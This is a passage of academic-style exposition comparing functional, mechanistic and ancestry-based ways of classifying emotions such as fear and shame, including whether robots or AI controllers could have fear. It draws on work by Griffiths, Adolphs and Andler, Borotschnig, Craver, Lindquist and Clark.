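Loaiza defends functionalism against Griffiths and others who classify emotions by ancestry. They disagree partly about why it matters that ordinary speakers are reluctant to say an octopus is really afraid. Loaiza replies that science can correct such intuitions, and that people may stop finding the idea strange if researchers learn more about octopuses. The more important dispute is over which classification leads to better science, and Loaiza makes two main points about it.

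Functionalists can hold that a state counts as fear because of what it does and still study its mechanisms and ancestry. The philosopher Jason Clark, for example, has argued that human pride is homologous to dominance displays in other primates, citing similar postures and shared neural mechanisms. Loaiza accepts these findings but denies that anyone needs them to apply the concept of pride.

Loaiza's description of functionalism is right, but it does not answer the argument from causal depth. The toy model shows what a functional category costs a researcher who wants to extend findings about mechanism. Take its first case, in which homologous traits match 92% of the time and separately evolved traits 20%. Suppose that fear, classified by function, occurs in five species of mammal and five species of octopus. Each group inherited its fear from an ancestor of its own, and the two groups evolved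 it separately. There are 45 possible pairs of species, 20 within a group and 25 across groups. A researcher who assumes that any two of the ten species share a mechanism will be right about 52% of the time:

(20 × 0.92 + 25 × 0.20) / 45 ≈ 0.52

A researcher who generalizes only within a group will be right 92% of the time. A functionalist who studies brains can do the same, but is then using ancestry to decide how far each finding extends. So Loaiza's first point is a good defence of using functional criteria to say which animals have fear, but it doesn't weaken Griffiths's claim about projectability.

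Loaiza also argues that requiring homology rules out hypotheses before anyone has tested them. Suppose an animal quickly escapes from whatever threatens it. Loaiza thinks we should be open to the idea that it is afraid even before we investigate the mechanism behind its behavior. If that mechanism turned out to be quite unlike ours, the discovery that fear can work in more than one way would be interesting in itself. Loaiza adds that researchers have to identify a state as fear before they can ask whether it works similarly in different species. Functional criteria would therefore come first, and Loaiza argues that even some of the tests for homology are functional.

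Griffiths could reply that he can still study how octopuses avoid danger. He would describe their response as analogous to fear and could test the same hypotheses about it. If so, the ancestry criterion restricts the use of a word but not the range of research. But Loaiza's point has more force against the second step of the argument from causal depth, the claim that there are usually several ways to perform a task. The only way to test this empirical claim is to compare lineages that evolved the same ability separately. Researchers have to group those lineages by function to compare them, even if they turn out to have little else in common. Griffiths therefore needs functional categories to support his own case, though he does not need to call every member of them fear.

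### Is functionalism too liberal?

Critics also object that functionalists attribute emotions too freely. The warehouse robot with the one-line rule responds to a sensor reading much as a thermostat responds to the temperature. If registering danger and retreating is enough for fear, the robot is afraid, and so is any machine with an automatic safety cut-off. Such a category would support few predictions, because its members share almost nothing beyond the behaviour that defines it.

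The functionalist can answer that the robot has only a reflex. It has one kind of input and one kind of output, nothing persists after the reading falls, and it does not choose between strategies. It therefore does not fit Loaiza's description of fear and lacks most of the features on Adolphs and Andler's list.

Unfortunately, an engineer can add many of these features very cheaply. Suppose the robot's sensors produce a danger reading *s* between 0 and 1, and the engineer adds an alarm variable *f* that changes at each time step *t* as follows:

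fₜ = 0.9fₜ₋₁ + 0.1sₜ

The alarm rises gradually while the crates are moving and takes about seven steps to fall by half once they stop. The engineer can make the robot slow down at a low level of alarm, reverse at a higher one and sound a horn at a higher one still. A microphone would give it a second source of danger readings, and one more rule could let the alarm override its deliveries. The robot would then have a graded, persistent state that has several causes and effects, takes control of its behaviour and is communicated to people nearby. All of this might take twenty lines of code, and many people would still hesitate to call it fear.

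We can either accept that the robot has a very simple form of fear or require fear to have a richer causal role. Hermann Borotschnig takes roughly the second course for emotions in general. *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness* (Borotschnig, 2025; revised and published in 2026) specifies eight components that a system must have before its control of behaviour counts as "emotion-like". These requirements are meant to exclude purely reactive machines and programs in which someone has simply named a variable "fear".

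The components work in a loop. The system first sorts its situation into a category, such as "threat approaching". It compares its needs, such as safety and energy, with their target levels, and the gaps produce an affective state with a valence, an intensity and a level of arousal. It also retrieves records of similar past situations, including how they affected it and which strategies worked. It uses the affective state and these records to score broad strategies such as seeking, avoiding, fleeing or resting, then turns the chosen strategy into an action that suits the circumstances. Afterwards it checks whether its needs are better satisfied and stores the episode for future use.

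Arousal affects how decisively the system chooses. In Borotschnig's example controller, if only fleeing and resting are available and fleeing scores higher by *d*, the weight on fleeing is

1 / (1 + e^(−d/τ))

where τ can be made to fall as arousal rises. Suppose *d* is 1. At low arousal, with τ = 1, fleeing gets 73% of the weight. At high arousal, with τ = 0.25, it gets 98%. The same evidence of danger therefore has a much larger effect on an aroused system than on a calm one, which is close to what people expect of fear.

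The twenty-line robot fails this test because it has no memory of past episodes and does not evaluate the results of its actions. Requiring a richer causal role therefore answers the charge of liberalism, but it has drawbacks.

Where to draw the line is partly a matter of choice. Borotschnig acknowledges this and describes the eight components as a minimum, leaving open what else an emotion might require. Anderson and Adolphs set a different minimum, looking for persistence but not requiring a memory for episodes. Borotschnig requires that memory, but the example controller recalculates its affective state at each step, and a fading average like the robot's alarm is optional. An insect that stays agitated for a minute after a shadow passes but stores no episodes might meet Anderson and Adolphs's standard and fail Borotschnig's. Functionalists would need a reason to prefer one standard, and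 similarity to what fear does in humans may not provide one, because human fear both persists and draws on memory.

A demanding role can also exclude too much. The more closely it follows human fear, the fewer animals will satisfy it, and functionalism loses some of the generality that made it attractive. A demanding role also begins to resemble a description of mechanism. Borotschnig's components specify how information flows between needs, memory and action, as well as which inputs lead to which outputs. This is still a kind of functionalism, because the components don't specify what the system is made of, but a system with a different internal organization would not qualify even if it behaved in exactly the same way.

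### Do the features come from folk belief?

The philosopher Andrea Scarantino raises a different problem in a comment published with Adolphs and Andler's article. Scarantino agrees that emotions are functional states, but thinks the listed features are platitudes of folk psychology, the everyday beliefs people use to explain one another's behaviour. Everyone already knows that emotions vary in strength, feel good or bad and can be hard to control. Researchers who derive the causal role of emotions from such beliefs may describe the common idea of emotion instead of emotions themselves. Scarantino draws a comparison with astronomers, who started from common beliefs about objects in the sky but did not try to preserve those beliefs.

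Scarantino also doubts that any single list could fit everything people call an emotion. One theory might cover states that are intense, brief, easily triggered and present in many species, while another might cover milder, longer states that depend on language and occur only in humans. This division is close to Griffiths's distinction between affect programs and complex emotions, but Scarantino does not use ancestry as the criterion.

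Adolphs and Andler reply that research has to start somewhere, that their list already has considerable scientific support, and that they expect to revise it. They see no need for separate theories of brief and lasting emotions, because duration and intensity are matters of degree. If emotions do fall into clusters, researchers can discover that by measuring them.

The reply deals with the worry about where the list came from, because a belief can begin as a platitude and survive testing. Adolphs and Andler are also willing to overrule common usage. They suspect that awe at music may not be an emotion, since it seems to lack many of the features on the list and has no obvious adaptive role. But Scarantino also asked how to decide between functionalist theories that depart from folk belief in different ways, and they offer little answer beyond the hope of better data. This matters for engineers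 because a robot built to satisfy the current list would match what people believe about emotions, and later research may show that some of those beliefs were wrong.

### What functionalists can say about machines

Functionalists have no objection in principle to emotions in machines. Adolphs writes that animals with very different brains, "and, in principle, even robots", could be in similar emotion states, because these states are defined by what they do. Adolphs and Andler also accept that a machine could have an emotion, provided that it preserves the structure of causes and effects that defines the emotion. These are claims about what is possible, and neither paper identifies a robot that has an emotion.

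It is less clear what we would need to know about the robot. Adolphs and Andler usually describe emotions by their present causal role, but they also want to know what an emotion is for. A laboratory rat gains nothing by freezing at a tone it has learned to fear, but they still call its state fear because the same state protected rats from danger in their natural environment. For a robot, they would look to its engineering instead of its evolution. They deny that an exact physical duplicate of a person would have emotions if it had no history. Scarantino objects that they mix two senses of "function", and that the aliens could explain present behaviour without knowing any history. If he is right, observing and testing the robot could be enough, whereas on Adolphs and Andler's view we would also need to know what its designers built the state to do, or how it came to have its role.

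Borotschnig's controller is a more concrete case that bears on the decision to set feelings aside. Borotschnig argues that a system can have all eight components without the features that leading theories associate with "access-like" consciousness, in which information is widely available for reasoning and control. The example controller has no shared workspace for making information available across the system, no representations of its own internal states and no running story of its life, and its learning is tightly restricted. Borotschnig does not claim to prove that such a system would be unconscious. But if the argument is right, an engineer could build emotion-like control without these features, and finding that control in a machine would not by itself be evidence that the machine feels anything.

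The philosopher Anand Vaidya argues in *Can machines have emotions?* (2024) that some emotions are essentially judgements. Suppose you are angry because someone has wronged you. You might get rid of the hot feeling and the tension in your body by meditating or controlling your breathing, while still judging that the person wronged you. Vaidya thinks you would still be angry, so the judgement is essential to anger and the feeling and bodily change are not. A machine that could make the right judgement could therefore be angry without feeling anything. Vaidya expects machines to eventually have general intelligence, and with it the access to information that judgement requires.

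The argument doesn't extend to every emotion. Vaidya thinks rage essentially involves a feeling, so a machine that felt nothing could be angry but never enraged. Vaidya also counts compassion and empathy as feelings.

A critic could say that after enough meditation you are no longer angry and merely believe that someone wronged you. Vaidya replies that people can keep the judgement while they calm down, and may act on it later. But the critic already accepts that the judgement survives, and disputes only whether the anger does too. A functionalist would ask what else the judgement still does. If it keeps drawing your attention back to the offence and makes you more likely to retaliate, much of the causal role of anger is still in place. If it does none of this, there is less reason to call it anger.

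Fear is an even harder case for Vaidya. Someone may judge a bridge perfectly safe and still be terrified while standing on it. Vaidya says this person has the feelings typical of fear but need not have the emotion. Yet the state plays most of the causal role of fear, because the height triggers it, it takes over the person's attention, and it makes them want to get off the bridge. Griffiths would count it as a clear example of an affect program. A functionalist who follows Adolphs and Andler would count it as fear, and would look for fear in a machine by testing how the machine responds to threats, whatever it judges about them.

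## The case for classifying emotions by their underlying mechanism

Testing how a machine responds to threats does not reveal how it produces those responses. Suppose two warehouse robots both slow down when crates start to shift, back away as the crates fall and stay cautious for a minute afterwards. One keeps a running level of alarm, like the twenty-line program described earlier. The other stores its last sixty sensor readings and counts how many were high. A functionalist can say the robots are in the same state, because each has an internal state with much the same causes and effects. Someone who classifies by mechanism will want to put the two robots' states in different categories.

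Under the mechanism criterion, two states are of the same kind if the same organization of parts and activities produces them. *Homeostatic Property Cluster Theory without Homeostatic Mechanisms* (Onishi and Serpico, 2021) quotes the philosopher Carl Craver, who defines mechanisms as entities and activities organized to do something "that the components could not do on their own". Ancestry is not part of this definition, so two animals that inherited fear from a common ancestor would have different kinds of state if the mechanism had changed enough in one of them. The mechanism of male development has changed in this way in some burrowing rodents.

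Griffiths's argument from causal depth is a good reason to classify emotions by mechanism, because it supports using ancestry only as a guide when researchers can't examine the mechanisms directly. Direct examination is a long way off for human brains, but engineers can already read every line of a simple robot's program, although large language models are much harder to interpret.

### When to split a category

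Many philosophers explain natural kinds in a similar way. On Richard Boyd's "homeostatic property cluster" theory, the members of a kind share a group of properties because some mechanism keeps those properties together. Craver (2009), in *Mechanisms and natural kinds*, lists Griffiths among the theory's defenders. Onishi and Serpico illustrate the theory's implications with examples from psychiatry. Psychiatrists should split schizophrenia into two disorders if two kinds of mechanism turned out to underlie it, and they should treat major and minor depression as one disorder if a single kind underlay both.

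Neuroscientists have already split memory by mechanism. *Dissociable Realization and Kind Splitting* (Craver, 2004) discusses the patient H.M. Surgeons removed the hippocampus on both sides of his brain to treat his severe epilepsy. Afterwards he could still learn new skills, but he could not retain new facts or events. From his case and animal studies, researchers concluded that separate mechanisms produce the two abilities, and that "memory" covers at least two kinds of thing.

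Craver argues that separate mechanisms are not always enough to justify a split. Either kidney can fail without the other, but nobody thinks that a person has two kinds of blood filtering, because both kidneys contain the same kind of mechanism and do the same job. Craver concludes that we split a category only when we can also distinguish the two things by their history and by their context, such as what triggers them and what part they play in the organism's life. Memory for skills and memory for events differ in both ways. Skill learning evolved much earlier, and people acquire skills by practising and use them differently from memories of events.

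The mechanism criterion still depends partly on function. Onishi and Serpico report Craver's view that a mechanism is always a mechanism for some phenomenon. A neuroscientist who looks for the mechanism of fear therefore needs some idea of what fear does before deciding which parts of the brain to include. This supports Loaiza's claim that functional criteria come first, but those criteria might be needed only to start the search. Once researchers find the mechanism, they could use it to revise the category they began with, as they did with memory.

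### How common is multiple realization?

If many different mechanisms can produce the same psychological state, classifying by mechanism will break up categories that psychologists find useful. Bechtel and Mundale (1997), in *Multiple Realizability Revisited*, argue that living things rarely produce the same state by different mechanisms. They base this on how neuroscientists map brains. Korbinian Brodmann, who published a map of the human cortex in 1909, drew on 55 species of mammal and gave the same number to areas he considered homologous. Researchers have since identified 32 visual areas in macaques, mainly to understand human vision. Brain imaging studies average results across people whose brains differ, and still find patterns. Bechtel and Mundale think this work would not succeed if different brains performed the same psychological functions in very different ways.

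They also explain why multiple realization seems so plausible. Putnam thought that humans and octopuses could both be hungry despite their different brains. Bechtel and Mundale argue that this example describes hunger coarsely, as whatever makes an animal seek food, but describes brains in enough detail to show every difference. The human and the octopus are in different psychological states too if hunger is described in more detail, including what the animal eats and how it looks for food, and they may be in the same kind of brain state if brains are described more coarsely. The longer version of the paper, *Multiple realizability revisited* (1999), adds that philosophers often fail to ask what a classification is for.

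A reply, *Testing Multiple Realizability*, objects that Bechtel and Mundale rely on the wrong evidence, because only separately evolved traits, not homologous ones, can show whether a task has more than one solution. In terms of the toy model, Bechtel and Mundale have shown that mammals often keep the mechanisms they inherit, so *r* is high, but not that separate lineages tend to evolve the same mechanism, which would make *S* high. This seems right, so the best tests will come from animals with differently built nervous systems.

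The philosophers Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro, whose 2016 book the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science cites, also doubt that multiple realization is as widespread as many assume. They count two mechanisms as different realizations only if the differences between them are relevant to how each does its job. A steel corkscrew and an aluminium one of the same design pull corks in the same way, so the difference in metal doesn't count. A corkscrew that uses levers and one that forces air under the cork are better candidates for multiple realization.

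Under this requirement, the mechanism criterion doesn't necessarily exclude machines. If what matters about the rat's circuit is how its parts interact, silicon components that interact the same way could be another example of the same mechanism. But some property of living cells may matter to how fear works, and then silicon would not be enough. To decide, we need to look at an actual mechanism in more detail.

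### The mammalian threat circuit

The best-studied candidate for a mechanism of fear is the circuit that lets mammals learn about threats. In a typical experiment, a rat hears a tone just before it receives a mild electric shock. After a few repetitions, the rat freezes when it hears the tone alone. The standard account, which owes much to LeDoux, has four main steps:

1. The ear sends signals to the auditory part of the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain. From there they reach the lateral amygdala, both directly and by a longer route through the auditory cortex.
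2. Signals about the shock reach some of the same cells. When the tone and the shock coincide, the connections that carry the tone grow stronger, until the tone alone can strongly excite the cells.
3. The lateral amygdala activates the central amygdala, partly through other cells in between.
4. The central amygdala acts on several regions lower in the brain. One of them, the periaqueductal grey, produces freezing. The hypothalamus helps raise blood pressure, and parts of the brainstem make the rat startle more easily.

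*The brain basis of emotion* (Lindquist, Wager and colleagues, 2012) reviews much of the evidence that the amygdala matters to fear. Electrical stimulation of the amygdala makes rats retreat. In people, amygdala activity increases when they hear a neutral tone previously paired with an unpleasant noise. People with amygdala damage show a weaker skin response during this kind of learning. One patient with amygdala damage on both sides of the brain reported no fear near snakes and spiders.

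However, the circuit doesn't produce everything people call fear. Lindquist and colleagues point out that rats can avoid the location of a threat, or kick bedding towards it, without relying on the amygdala. Amygdala activity falls in people preparing to give a speech. If these responses also differ from freezing in their triggers and uses, Craver's test would favour splitting fear into several kinds.

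Even if we consider only the response to the tone, we still have to decide which features of the circuit another system would need to share. There are at least four options:

| What has to match | What could qualify |
|---|---|
| Cells and transmitters | Other mammals, and perhaps a device that contains living brain tissue |
| Wiring | A chip with counterparts of the thalamus, the parts of the amygdala and the regions they control, connected in the same way |
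| Computation | A program that learns and responds by the same rules, however its parts are connected |
| Division of labour | Any system with one part that detects danger, another that stores what it has learned and another that selects a defence |

The first option would exclude every conventional computer. It would be a strange requirement if cells' chemistry matters only because it lets them pass signals and change their connections. But it is the right level for a researcher who wants to know whether a sedative that calms rats will calm people, because drugs act on particular receptors, which the chip in the second row lacks.

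Knowing how a system is wired allows other predictions. In the rat, one region influences freezing, blood pressure and startle, so damage to it can weaken all three. An engineer who disabled the corresponding part of the chip should see several defences fail together. A program that used the same learning rule but controlled each defence separately might not show this pattern.

The third option is more permissive. A simple model of the computation comes from the psychologists Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner, who proposed in 1972 that animals learn from the difference between what they expect and what happens. If *V* is how strongly the rat expects a shock after the tone, each trial changes it as follows:

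V_new = V + α(λ − V)

Here α is the speed of learning, and λ is 1 if the shock occurs and 0 if it doesn't. With α = 0.3, the expectation starts at 0 and rises to 0.30, 0.51 and 0.66 after the first three shocks. If the fourth tone comes without a shock, the expectation falls to 0.46. A robot could use this rule to learn which sounds come before falling crates.

But a dog learning that a bell comes before food may follow the same rule, so the rule alone can't distinguish fear from the pleasant expectation of a meal. To distinguish them, we have to add that in fear the expected event is a threat and the expectation leads to defensive behaviour. These additions describe fear's causal role.

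The fourth option is hardly different from functionalism. The twenty-line robot would qualify as having fear if it were modified slightly to store which sounds came before danger. Anyone who thinks this robot has no fear needs to choose a stricter option or add requirements.

### The problem of grain

The choice between these options is an example of the problem of grain, or how finely to describe a mechanism. If the description is very fine, no two people have the same mechanism for fear. A woman bitten by a dog as a child has brain connections that her sister lacks. Even one rat's mechanism changes a little with each shock, so its fear on Monday and its fear on Tuesday would be different kinds of state. If the description is too coarse, almost any system that detects danger and responds to it meets the criterion, and classifying by mechanism no longer adds anything to classifying by function.

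Bechtel and Mundale advise using the same grain for psychological states as for brain states. This prevents an unfair comparison but leaves open which grain to use. They think the choice depends on the purpose of the comparison. Craver similarly argues that, for mechanisms in general, human conventions partly determine which mechanisms define a kind, when two mechanisms are of the same type, and where one mechanism ends and another begins.

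The last of these decisions matters a good deal for machines. Someone could define the mechanism of fear so that it ends at the signals leaving the central amygdala, or so that it includes the heart, the adrenal glands and the signals they send back to the brain. A program with no body might meet the first definition but would fail the second, whatever it computed. The disagreement is about how much of the animal to count as part of the mechanism, so studying the amygdala more closely won't settle it.

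The criterion is still not arbitrary, because once a researcher has chosen a purpose, whether two systems are alike in the ways that matter for it is an empirical question. Griffiths accepts a similar limit on ancestral categories, which are natural only relative to certain kinds of property. Researchers can sensibly use the coarsest description that still supports the predictions they want to make. A pharmacologist would then compare receptors, while someone who wants to know how quickly a robot will stop fearing a harmless sound could compare learning rules. But people who ask whether a robot is afraid often have no particular prediction in mind.

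### Does human fear have one mechanism?

The criterion uses human fear as its reference point, so it works best if human fear has a single mechanism, at least at some useful level of detail. Lindquist and colleagues tested one version of this idea, the "locationist" hypothesis that each basic emotion has its own brain region. On this view, fear depends on the amygdala, disgust on the insula, anger on the orbitofrontal cortex and sadness on the anterior cingulate cortex.

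They combined brain imaging studies published between 1990 and 2007 in which people either experienced one of five emotions or perceived it in others. They looked for regions that were consistent (active whenever a particular emotion occurred) and specific (active only for that emotion). They first identified places that were more often active for one emotion than for the rest, compared with activity elsewhere in the brain. They then checked whether studies of that emotion were more likely than other studies to report activity within 10 millimetres of those places.

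Every brain region that was active for one emotion was also active for at least one other. The amygdala was often active when people perceived fear, for example in someone's face, but by the second test it was just as likely to be active for other emotions. When people experienced fear themselves, it was no more active than expected by chance. It was more closely associated with the experience of disgust.

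Lindquist and colleagues concluded that the results favour constructionism. On their account, the brain assembles fear from more general operations, such as representing the state of the body and using past experience to interpret it. The amygdala responds to things that are new, uncertain or important, as frightening things often are. If so, there may be a mechanism for each operation but no separate mechanism for fear.

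The results don't rule out that two emotions depend on different cells in the same region, because imaging measures changes in blood flow or similar signals across large numbers of cells. An emotion could also have a distinctive pattern of activity across many regions, none of which is specific to it. *Identifying Emotions on the Basis of Neural Activation* gives this second possibility as a reason to train computer programs to recognize whole patterns.

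In *A Bayesian Model of Category-Specific Emotional Brain Responses*, Wager, Kang and colleagues (2015) used data from 148 studies with 2,159 participants to train a model to predict whether a study concerned fear, anger, disgust, sadness or happiness from the locations of brain activity. They tested it only on studies left out of its training. It was right 66% of the time on average, compared with 20% for guessing, and its accuracy ranged from 43% for anger to 86% for fear. Differences in method could explain some of this accuracy, since 90% of the fear studies used visual images but only half of the sadness studies did. When they controlled for how the emotions had been induced, accuracy was still 61%.

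Other researchers have found patterns in individual people. *Discrete neural signatures of basic emotions* reports three experiments that used short films or mental imagery to induce six emotions. A program could recognize the emotions across both methods and across individuals. Chang, Gianaros and colleagues (2015), in *A Sensitive and Specific Neural Signature for Picture-Induced Negative Affect*, developed a brain activity pattern for negative emotion using data from 121 people and tested it on another 61. It distinguished strong from weak reactions to unpleasant pictures with 93.5% accuracy, but it did not identify particular emotions such as fear. Horikawa, Cowen and colleagues (2020), in *The Neural Representation of Visually Evoked Emotion Is High-Dimensional, Categorical, and Distributed*, predicted dozens of emotions from brain activity evoked by 2,185 videos.

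These studies show that brain activity contains information about which emotion someone has, but they don't show that all cases of one emotion share a mechanism. Suppose fear of heights activates region A, fear of spiders activates region B, and anger activates region C. A program that learns "A or B means fear, and C means anger" will always be right, although the two fears have no region in common. Its accuracy shows that fear differs from anger, but to show that cases of fear are alike, researchers need to train a program on one sort of fear and test it on another.

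Tests across different situations give mixed evidence. The program that recognized emotions across films and imagery must have relied on something the two had in common. But *More than labels* describes earlier work by some of the same researchers in which most of the patterns that predicted fear depended on what people were afraid of. The regions that predicted stronger fear of heights differed from those that predicted stronger fear of spiders. The researchers suggest that fear may be a collection of brain states that varies with the person and the situation.

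Saarimaki (2023) may help reconcile some of these findings. When people watched emotional films, some areas of the cortex responded in much the same way across emotions, while responses in regions beneath the cortex were more localized and more specific to particular emotions. We would expect roughly this pattern if people have a few distinct defensive circuits and use more general processes to interpret what is happening. But Wager and colleagues found that areas of the cortex also helped to distinguish emotions, and they reject theories that locate emotion mainly beneath the cortex.

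The threat circuit is a safer reference point than human fear as a whole. Researchers have tested the circuit by stimulating and damaging its parts, which provides better evidence of a mechanism than a pattern in a brain scan. But a machine with a matching mechanism would share only one part of what people call fear.

### A vulnerable body as a mechanistic requirement

Some researchers think a machine would need more than the right circuit. In *Homeostasis and soft robotics in the design of feeling machines*, Man and Damasio (2019) start from homeostasis, the process by which living things keep their internal states within survivable limits. They regard feelings as mental expressions of how well this regulation is going. They propose using soft materials that resemble living tissue to build robots that have to regulate themselves in a similar way, and expect such robots to have "equivalents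 to feeling".

The requirement is mechanistic because it concerns how the machine's parts depend on one another. Many robots monitor their batteries, and a programmer can program any robot to keep a number called "health" above 50. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022) argue in *Need is All You Need* that earlier systems of this sort were not vulnerable, because their actions did not affect their own ability to operate. A vulnerable machine's mistakes would damage the parts it uses to perceive and decide.

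Man and colleagues tried the idea in a neural network that identifies handwritten digits. Each digit can affect the network's learning rate, which controls how much the network changes after each example. The digits 0 to 4 lower the rate and 5 to 9 raise it. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network can accept or reject the effect of the current digit. It simulates both choices and takes the one that would make it more accurate on recent images.

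To make the environment unstable, the researchers repeatedly swapped the labels of two digits, so that images of zeros might then count as nines. When the labels stayed fixed, the self-regulating network did slightly worse than an ordinary one with a constant learning rate. With 500 swaps in each pass through the data, the ordinary network's accuracy fell almost to chance, while the self-regulating network kept improving.

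This network is probably not vulnerable in the way the proposal requires. In Man and colleagues' pseudocode, the change in the learning rate depends on which digit the network predicts, even if the prediction is wrong. A wrong prediction of a 3, for example, has the same effect on the learning rate as a correct one. An animal that eats a poisonous berry, however, is poisoned even if it mistook the berry for a safe one. The network may have done well simply because it adjusted its learning rate to suit recent conditions. Man and colleagues did not compare it with standard methods for adjusting learning rates, such as the Adam optimizer.

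The experiment also doesn't test for feeling, or for fear in particular. Homeostasis is involved in hunger, thirst and fatigue as much as in fear. To get closer to fear, an engineer would have to combine a vulnerable body with something like the threat circuit, so that the machine learned which events came before damage and defended itself in advance.

Others have turned the requirement into a more functional one. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, sets out how artificial agents could monitor internal variables such as energy, temperature and mechanical strain. What matters is how these variables guide the agent's behaviour, whatever their physical origin. Candia-Rivera makes no claim that such agents would have subjective experiences. In one version, the agent's reward at each step is

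reward = task reward − λ × internal cost

where the internal cost rises as the variables leave their safe ranges, and λ (unrelated to the λ in the learning rule) controls how much this matters. Candia-Rivera suggests that this may prevent success at a task from making up for severe internal instability. But that depends on the numbers. If a task is worth 10 points and the weighted internal cost is 4, the agent still gains 6 points by harming itself.

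An engineer could raise λ until the agent always protected itself, and it might then behave much like a vulnerable machine. But the internal cost could still be only a number, with no effect on the agent's ability to perceive or decide. A functionalist might see no important difference between the two machines. Under Man and Damasio's proposal the difference is essential, and to meet their requirement, an engineer would have to build a machine that can be damaged by its own mistakes.

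## Whether shared ancestry can be established without appeal to function

Researchers need some idea of what fear does before they can look for its mechanism, and those who trace its ancestry may need one too. Emotions leave no fossils, so most of the evidence that two species inherited an emotion from a common ancestor comes from living animals, and much of it concerns behavior. If biologists can recognize homologous emotions only by what those emotions do, classifying emotions by ancestry may not be a real alternative to classifying them by function.

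### Tests for homologous behaviour

In 1952 the German zoologist Adolf Remane set out criteria for deciding whether two body parts are homologous. Ethologists later adapted them to behaviour, and Ereshefsky recommends using them for psychological states too. Jason Clark has added a test based on development, as Loaiza reports. Together they make four tests:

- **Position:** the two behaviours occupy the same place in a larger pattern. Two species of *Tilapia*, a group of fish, wag their tails in ways that look different, but ethologists treat the movements as homologous because they come at the same point in courtship.
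- **Special quality:** the behaviours share features so complex or distinctive that they are unlikely to have evolved twice. Ethologists apply this test to web weaving in spiders, which involves several quite different steps.
- **Intermediate forms:** a graded series of behaviours connects a simple version to a more complex one. Ethologists often look for such series in ritualized behaviour.
- **Shared development:** the same developmental mechanisms or constraints produce both behaviours.

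Ereshefsky points out that researchers can apply the tests of position and special quality using evidence from living species alone. This partly answers the worry that too little is known about the history of psychological traits to test claims about it.

### Shame in humans and other mammals

In *Relations of homology between higher cognitive emotions and basic emotions*, Clark (2009) uses shame to argue that some complex emotions have homologues in other animals. In many mammals, an animal that meets a higher-ranking one shrinks, looks away, and hides or flees. The display signals that it accepts its lower rank, which appeases the dominant animal. Clark regards the state behind this display as a basic form of shame.

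Humans still respond to dominant people in this way, but they also feel shame in other situations. They compete for prestige as well as power, and can feel ashamed when they lose prestige. They can also feel ashamed after breaking a norm, and showing this shame signals that they know the norm and still want to cooperate. These forms of shame require more thought, including some awareness of how one appears to others. Clark argues that they are homologous to the basic form.

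The test of position gives this some support. In all these cases, something threatens an individual's standing, and the individual responds by withdrawing or placating others. But the match depends on how one describes the situation. Losing a fight and breaking a promise affect different kinds of social status, and Clark accepts that the two forms of shame may not have the same social role when described in more detail.

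The evidence from special quality is more detailed. People who have lost prestige or broken a norm still show the same display. The prospect of others judging them badly also strongly activates the HPA axis, a hormonal system involved in stress, and inflammatory immune responses. In other animals, stress hormones rise temporarily in the losers of dominance contests, and subordinates tend to have higher levels than dominant animals. A critic could say these are general responses to threat, but Clark replies that some are specific to shame.

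The displays may also look alike because they do the same job. Suppose human shame and animal submission share five features, and that each would have an 80% chance of surviving in both if the two were homologous. If each feature had a 50% chance of appearing in a separately evolved display, all five would be about ten times as likely under homology (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33, compared with 0.5⁵ ≈ 0.03). But shrinking and looking away make an animal seem harmless, which any signal of submission probably has to do. If this raises the chance of each feature evolving separately to 70%, the full set is only about twice as likely under homology (0.33 compared with 0.17). The numbers are invented and the calculation assumes the features are independent, but the example shows why useful features can be poor evidence of common descent.

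Clark's best evidence is therefore a display that seems to do no good after a loss of prestige. Someone who has just lost prestige is not usually about to be attacked, and looking weak makes them less attractive to others. The display makes more sense as a leftover from dominance contests, where it discouraged further aggression. Here, the lack of an apparent function is a reason to explain the display by ancestry.

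The evidence for intermediate forms is weaker. Clark notes that apes have more advanced cognitive abilities than rats, including some understanding of other minds, and a correspondingly wider range of emotional responses. This shows that the abilities human shame requires did not appear all at once. A better intermediate would be an ape that showed the submission display after losing prestige, without any threat from a dominant animal.

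Clark did not apply the test of shared development to shame in the 2009 paper. According to a common theory of child development, basic emotions appear during roughly the first year, while shame appears between 18 months and four years, once children can recognize norms and think about other minds. In the research profile *Jason A. Clark*, Clark mentions having argued that simpler forms of shame and pride also occur early in human development. To show that shame passes the test, however, researchers would need evidence that the same developmental mechanisms produce the simple and complex forms. Failing the test would not rule out shared ancestry, because, as Ereshefsky notes, human and chicken digits are homologous although different developmental processes produce them.

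There is a reasonable case that human shame inherited its posture and some of its physiology from submission in other mammals. It is less clear that the whole psychological state is homologous. Clark also finds the evidence clearest for behaviour, expression and hormones, and harder to interpret for the brain.

### Serial homology and the division of emotions

If the two forms of shame are homologous, the basic form might have gradually turned into the complex one, so that humans now have a single, more elaborate kind of shame. Or humans might have both forms as serial homologues, which are repeated versions of a trait within one organism, such as the vertebrae of a spine. These copies can evolve in different directions.

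Behaviour can be repeated in this way too. Many male birds court females with movements that resemble pecking at food. The movements began as a way to eat, then showed females that the male had found food, and finally became a courtship display that needs no food. The birds still peck when they eat, so the old and new versions coexist. Clark suggests that shame over prestige and norms may have evolved in the same way from the response to dominant animals, with the original response left intact.

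Under another test, which Ereshefsky attributes to the biologist Colin Patterson, finding two traits in the same organism counts against the claim that they are different states of one homologue. Finding two separate forms of shame in one human would therefore count against the claim that one form had turned into the other. Treating the two forms as serial homologues would avoid this problem, because serial homologues normally occur together.

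Some psychologists distinguish hubristic pride, which is close to arrogance, from authentic pride in an achievement. Clark has similarly proposed that these two are serial homologues. *Further Thoughts on the Evolution of Pride's Two Facets* (2010), a reply to Clark, argues instead that both probably evolved as complex emotions that solve different, uniquely human problems. But this difference in function would not rule out serial homology, since copies of a trait often acquire different functions. Evidence that the two share little in their development or physiology would be a stronger objection.

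Serial homology would change Griffiths's division of emotions without abolishing it. Shame would still have two forms, one closer to an affect program and one that depends on elaborate thought. But Griffiths had argued that complex emotions have no homologues among the basic ones, and that grouping them with basic emotions relies on shallow similarities of function. If Clark is right, findings about basic shame give us some reason to expect similar mechanisms in complex shame. Clark thinks the same is true of anger, and perhaps of guilt and jealousy, though researchers would have to establish each case separately.

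The further the two forms have diverged, the less we could learn about one from the other. An insect's mouthparts are serial homologues of its legs, but we would learn little about how it walks by studying how it chews. Griffiths could therefore accept the homology and still argue that psychologists need separate theories of the two forms.

Ereshefsky suggests that fear that depends on beliefs and fear that doesn't would probably be homologous if they formed an evolutionary sequence. The ancestry criterion might then cover months of worry about losing a job as well as jumping back from a snake, which would bring it closer to what people ordinarily call fear.

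### Are the tests for homology really functional?

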